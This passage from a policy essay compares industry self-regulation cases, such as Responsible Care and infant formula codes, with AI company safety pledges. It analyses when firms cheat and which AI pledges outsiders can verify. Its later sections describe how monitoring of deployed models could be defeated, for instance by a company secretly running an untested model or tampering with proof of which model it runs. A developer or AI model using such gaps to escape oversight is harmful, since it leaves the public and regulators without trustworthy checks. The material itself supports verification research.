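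Accidents may be an exception. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%. To correct for self-selection, they used regulatory pressure over pollution, which they assumed affected whether firms joined but did not directly affect accidents. This assumption is questionable because a company under pressure over pollution might also make its plants safer. When they instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, so the direction of the effect is better supported than its size.

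The model plausibly explains the difference between accidents and pollution. A company can hardly hide an explosion, and it has some reason of its own to prevent one, since an explosion damages its plant and may injure its staff. Pollution figures were public too, but the code set no level for emissions, so no figure could prove that a company had broken it.

### Responsible Care after outside certification

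In 2002 the trade association announced that independent auditors would have to certify every member. According to Quality Digest, a trade magazine, the association's leaders acted partly because performance had levelled off in some areas and outsiders were calling for independent oversight. Certification began in 2005, and all members had to complete their audits by the end of 2007.

This change should have raised the chance of detection, and researchers could compare members with non-members before and after it. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) makes this comparison for 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. After correcting for firms' choice to join, it finds no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna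 and Vidovic, 2018) uses the same method for 1,136 plants and finds no significant effect on accidents. Neither result proves that the effect was zero. Serious accidents are rare, so a study can easily miss a modest improvement.

The results may be explained by what the auditors checked. According to an earlier draft of the emissions study, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado's *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2013), certification required a company to have a management system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but did not require any particular level of emissions. A company could therefore pass the audit without reducing its pollution. The draft also reports that laws and regulations covered 75% of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988, so non-members also had to do much of what the auditors checked.

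The American Chemistry Council, as the association is now called, reports that its members' worker safety record in 2024 was almost three times better than that of the chemical industry overall. This comparison does not correct for differences between firms that join and those that don't.

The programme may have helped the industry's reputation even though it did not reduce pollution. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical firm harmed the others more after a major industry crisis, and less once the programme existed. In the model, firms receive the shared benefit only if they pay for compliance, but in practice a trade association can also protect a shared reputation by persuading the public. King and Lenox contrast this with fishing, where overfishing depletes the stock whatever people believe. If accidents did fall, however, members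 may have earned part of their better reputation.

The American nuclear industry had more success, according to research by Joseph Rees that King and Lenox describe. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, nuclear operators set up their own institute to inspect plants. The industry had fewer firms than chemicals did, and regulation limited competition between them. The institute could also turn to the federal nuclear regulator, and twice gave it an assessment of a plant. In one case, the regulator inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down. King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes rely on impartial checks and on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. Responsible Care added impartial checks in 2005, but still had no comparable sanction.

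### The cases compared

In this table, the last column counts the years from each text to the first binding rules that covered a substantial part of it.

| Case | Firms | Who could see a breach | Cost of complying | Main carrier | Measured result | Years until binding law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA rules, 1976 | No count | Rivals, local committees, NIH | High until 1979, then lower | Research grants | About half of firms had registered a safety committee by 1987 | Under 1 in Cambridge, 14 in Europe |
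| Infant formula code, 1981 | 18 with 76% of sales, plus others | Anyone for adverts, few people for gifts | High, in lost sales | Reputation | 64% of women surveyed in eight countries had recently seen promotion | 9 or fewer in nine countries; 48 had no law after 43 |
| Medicines promotion criteria, 1988 | No count | Doctors and rivals | Low to moderate | Industry complaints schemes | 536 British cases with breaches, 2004–2012 | Law ran alongside |
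| Responsible Care, 1989 | 130–160 | The firm itself, then auditors | Chosen by each firm | Reputation | No fall in pollution, possibly fewer accidents | About 13 for most activities |
| Good clinical practice, 1996 | All firms seeking approval | Inspectors | Moderate, with savings on repeat trials | Drug regulators | No estimate of effect | 8 in Europe |
| Bonn Guidelines, 2002 | Many, no count | Almost nobody once a sample had left | Low at first, higher if a product succeeded | Contracts | No compliance rate, low awareness outside pharmaceuticals | 12 |
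| Trial registration, 2004 | 575 with registered trials in October 2005 | Any editor or reader | Low | Journals | Registered studies rose 73% in under five months | 3 in the US |
| DNA order screening, 2009 | 5 founders, many others | Almost nobody | Moderate, rising relative to price | Reputation and fear of liability | No industry-wide rate | No general US law after 17 |
| White House AI pledge, 2023 | 16 | Anyone for documents, insiders for the rest | Mostly low | Reputation | Average score of 53% | 1 in Europe, 2 in California |
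| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 | 1 | Mainly insiders | Potentially very high | Reputation | Dropped after 29 months without a pause | None |
| Seoul AI pledge, 2024 | 20 | Anyone for the frameworks | Low to publish | Reputation and a deadline | 12 published a framework | About 1 in California |
| White House Accord, 2026 | 6 | Auditors and company boards | Unknown | Reputation | Too early to measure | None |

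The number of firms is a poor predictor of compliance in these cases. Trial registration involved hundreds of companies and had one of the clearest results, while a few large companies dominate the sale of infant formula and still break the code widely. Verifiability is a better predictor, but mainly where someone who sees a breach can penalize the company. The twelve cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one factor, and in several of them nobody measured compliance.

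### Cases that fit the model badly

Trial registration fits the pattern badly because journal editors made the number of firms irrelevant. Registration, like good clinical practice, had a gatekeeper. Editors required a registration number from every company that wanted to publish, so adding companies did not make a breach harder to find. The penalty also fell only on the company that had failed to register.

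For infant formula, the model's assumption that c is less than b may be false. If all companies stopped promoting formula to new mothers, some mothers would breastfeed for longer and the whole industry would sell less. Most of the benefit would go to babies and their families. Companies that gain little from one another's restraint have no reason to preserve cooperation, so they would keep advertising even if campaigners caught every breach. A boycott changed Nestlé's calculation for a time because it imposed a cost on Nestlé alone.

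The 1974 pause in recombinant DNA research seems to have held without inspections, partly because it was short and partly because the scientists themselves were worried about the hazard. The model doesn't account for people who comply because they think a rule is right. Mutual monitoring also can't explain why the large DNA companies screen their orders, because rivals can't see whether they do. Each company has its own reason to screen because it fears liability.

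### Why a handful of AI companies may still fail

The White House Accord has six signatories, the largest number that could restrain one another in the worked example. This offers little reassurance, because the example assumes patient firms and a moderate cost.

A company that expects the next two years to decide who leads the market cares less about cooperation afterwards. If d falls from 0.9 to 0.5, all future cooperation is worth only 1 to each firm. With five firms, cheating still gains 1.4, so they would cheat even if they were certain to be caught. A higher cost has a similar effect. If c rises from 2 to 2.8 and d stays at 0.9, each of the five firms gains 2.2 by cheating and loses at most 1.8. Publishing a framework is cheap enough to avoid this problem, but a pause of several months may not be.

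The industry also can't keep the number of firms fixed. Companies outside a pledge, as DeepSeek and Alibaba are outside the Seoul commitments, can gain customers while the signatories wait. As with infant formula, much of the benefit of caution goes to the public, so mutual restraint may cost the companies more than it is worth to them.

Punishment is also difficult. If one developer secretly skips a safety test, the others could skip theirs in response, but that would increase the danger they had agreed to reduce. Anthropic's current conditions for a delay partly resemble the model's strategy because they depend on what competitors do, and Anthropic often can't see that.

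Nuclear arms control between the United States and Russia shows that two parties can stop cooperating even when they have good information. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the New START treaty allowed each side to inspect the other's weapons sites. Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would keep to the limits on warheads, but neither could easily confirm that the other was doing so. States differ from companies in many ways, but an unrelated dispute could also end cooperation between AI companies.

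### Which AI pledges outsiders can check

At present, outsiders can check what AI companies publish much more easily than what they do.

| Pledge | What anyone can check | What requires access to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Whether it exists, when it appeared and how it has changed | Whether staff follow it |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | Whether the company reports tests | How thorough the tests were and whether it left out results |
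| Protect model weights | Whether the company describes its security | Whether the security would stop a thief |
| Reward people who report flaws | The terms of the programme | How the company handles the reports |
| Pause when safeguards are inadequate | Release dates and announcements | Whether training and internal use have stopped |
| Hire an outside auditor | The auditor's name, if the company announces it | What the auditor saw and found |

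Outsiders can also test a released model, for example by trying to get around its safety rules. They learn something about the finished safeguards this way, but little about the tests the company ran before release.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten methods for detecting secret data centres and forbidden training runs. Governments could use five of them without the suspected country's permission: satellite images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs records and financial intelligence. Three involve inspections of data centres, chip factories or AI developers. The other two depend on special hardware that would track a chip's location or report its use for a forbidden purpose.

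Wasil and his co-authors wrote about agreements between states, and several of their methods would do little to check a company's pledge. Energy monitoring, for example, could let an observer roughly estimate how many calculations a data centre performs. But a company that had promised to pause training could use the same chips to serve customers, so its electricity use might hardly change.

Inspections of developers are more relevant than satellite monitoring. Inspectors would interview staff, read documents and records of training runs, and possibly review code. They could find out whether a company had finished a test before it launched a model, which satellites can't detect. They would also see trade secrets, so companies have reason to limit what inspectors can examine.

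Whistleblowers can reveal a breach even where inspectors have no right to enter. The American securities regulator pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Merrill Lynch agreed in 2016 to pay $415 million for misusing customers' money, and three people who had reported it later shared $83 million. A voluntary pledge carries no penalties to fund such rewards, so a comparable scheme for AI would need a law or a separate fund. Staff may also hesitate to report conduct that breaks a pledge but not the law.

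*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to monitor AI systems already in use, verify claims about them or enforce rules on them. Fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial products, which means only that a major provider uses the underlying technology. Ansari finds that the methods' readiness depends on the cooperation of the company running the model, which is the company under suspicion when someone checks a pledge. It might claim to be running a tested model while running another, or tamper with the technical proof of which model it uses. None of the 20 methods is adequate against a highly capable state that runs its own models. The ratings are largely one researcher's judgement, although a second person re-rated seven of the methods and agreed exactly on five.

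Ansari also discusses proposals that cloud providers keep records and check how customers use the computing power they rent out. The providers could then act as gatekeepers for AI developers that depend on them. The idea works less well for Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which develop AI and run their own data centres. Detailed monitoring of a model in use would also expose what its users ask, which raises privacy problems that inspecting training records mostly avoids.

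Arms control offers some evidence of how much access matters. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspection process, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it. The United States rejected one proposed verification method partly to protect proprietary information. Inspectors can also miss violations. After an opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, the International Atomic Energy Agency was able to inspect the sites and confirm violations because it already had the authority to inspect. Outside evaluators at an AI company can follow up a tip in this way only if their agreement lets them examine records they did not know about when they signed it.
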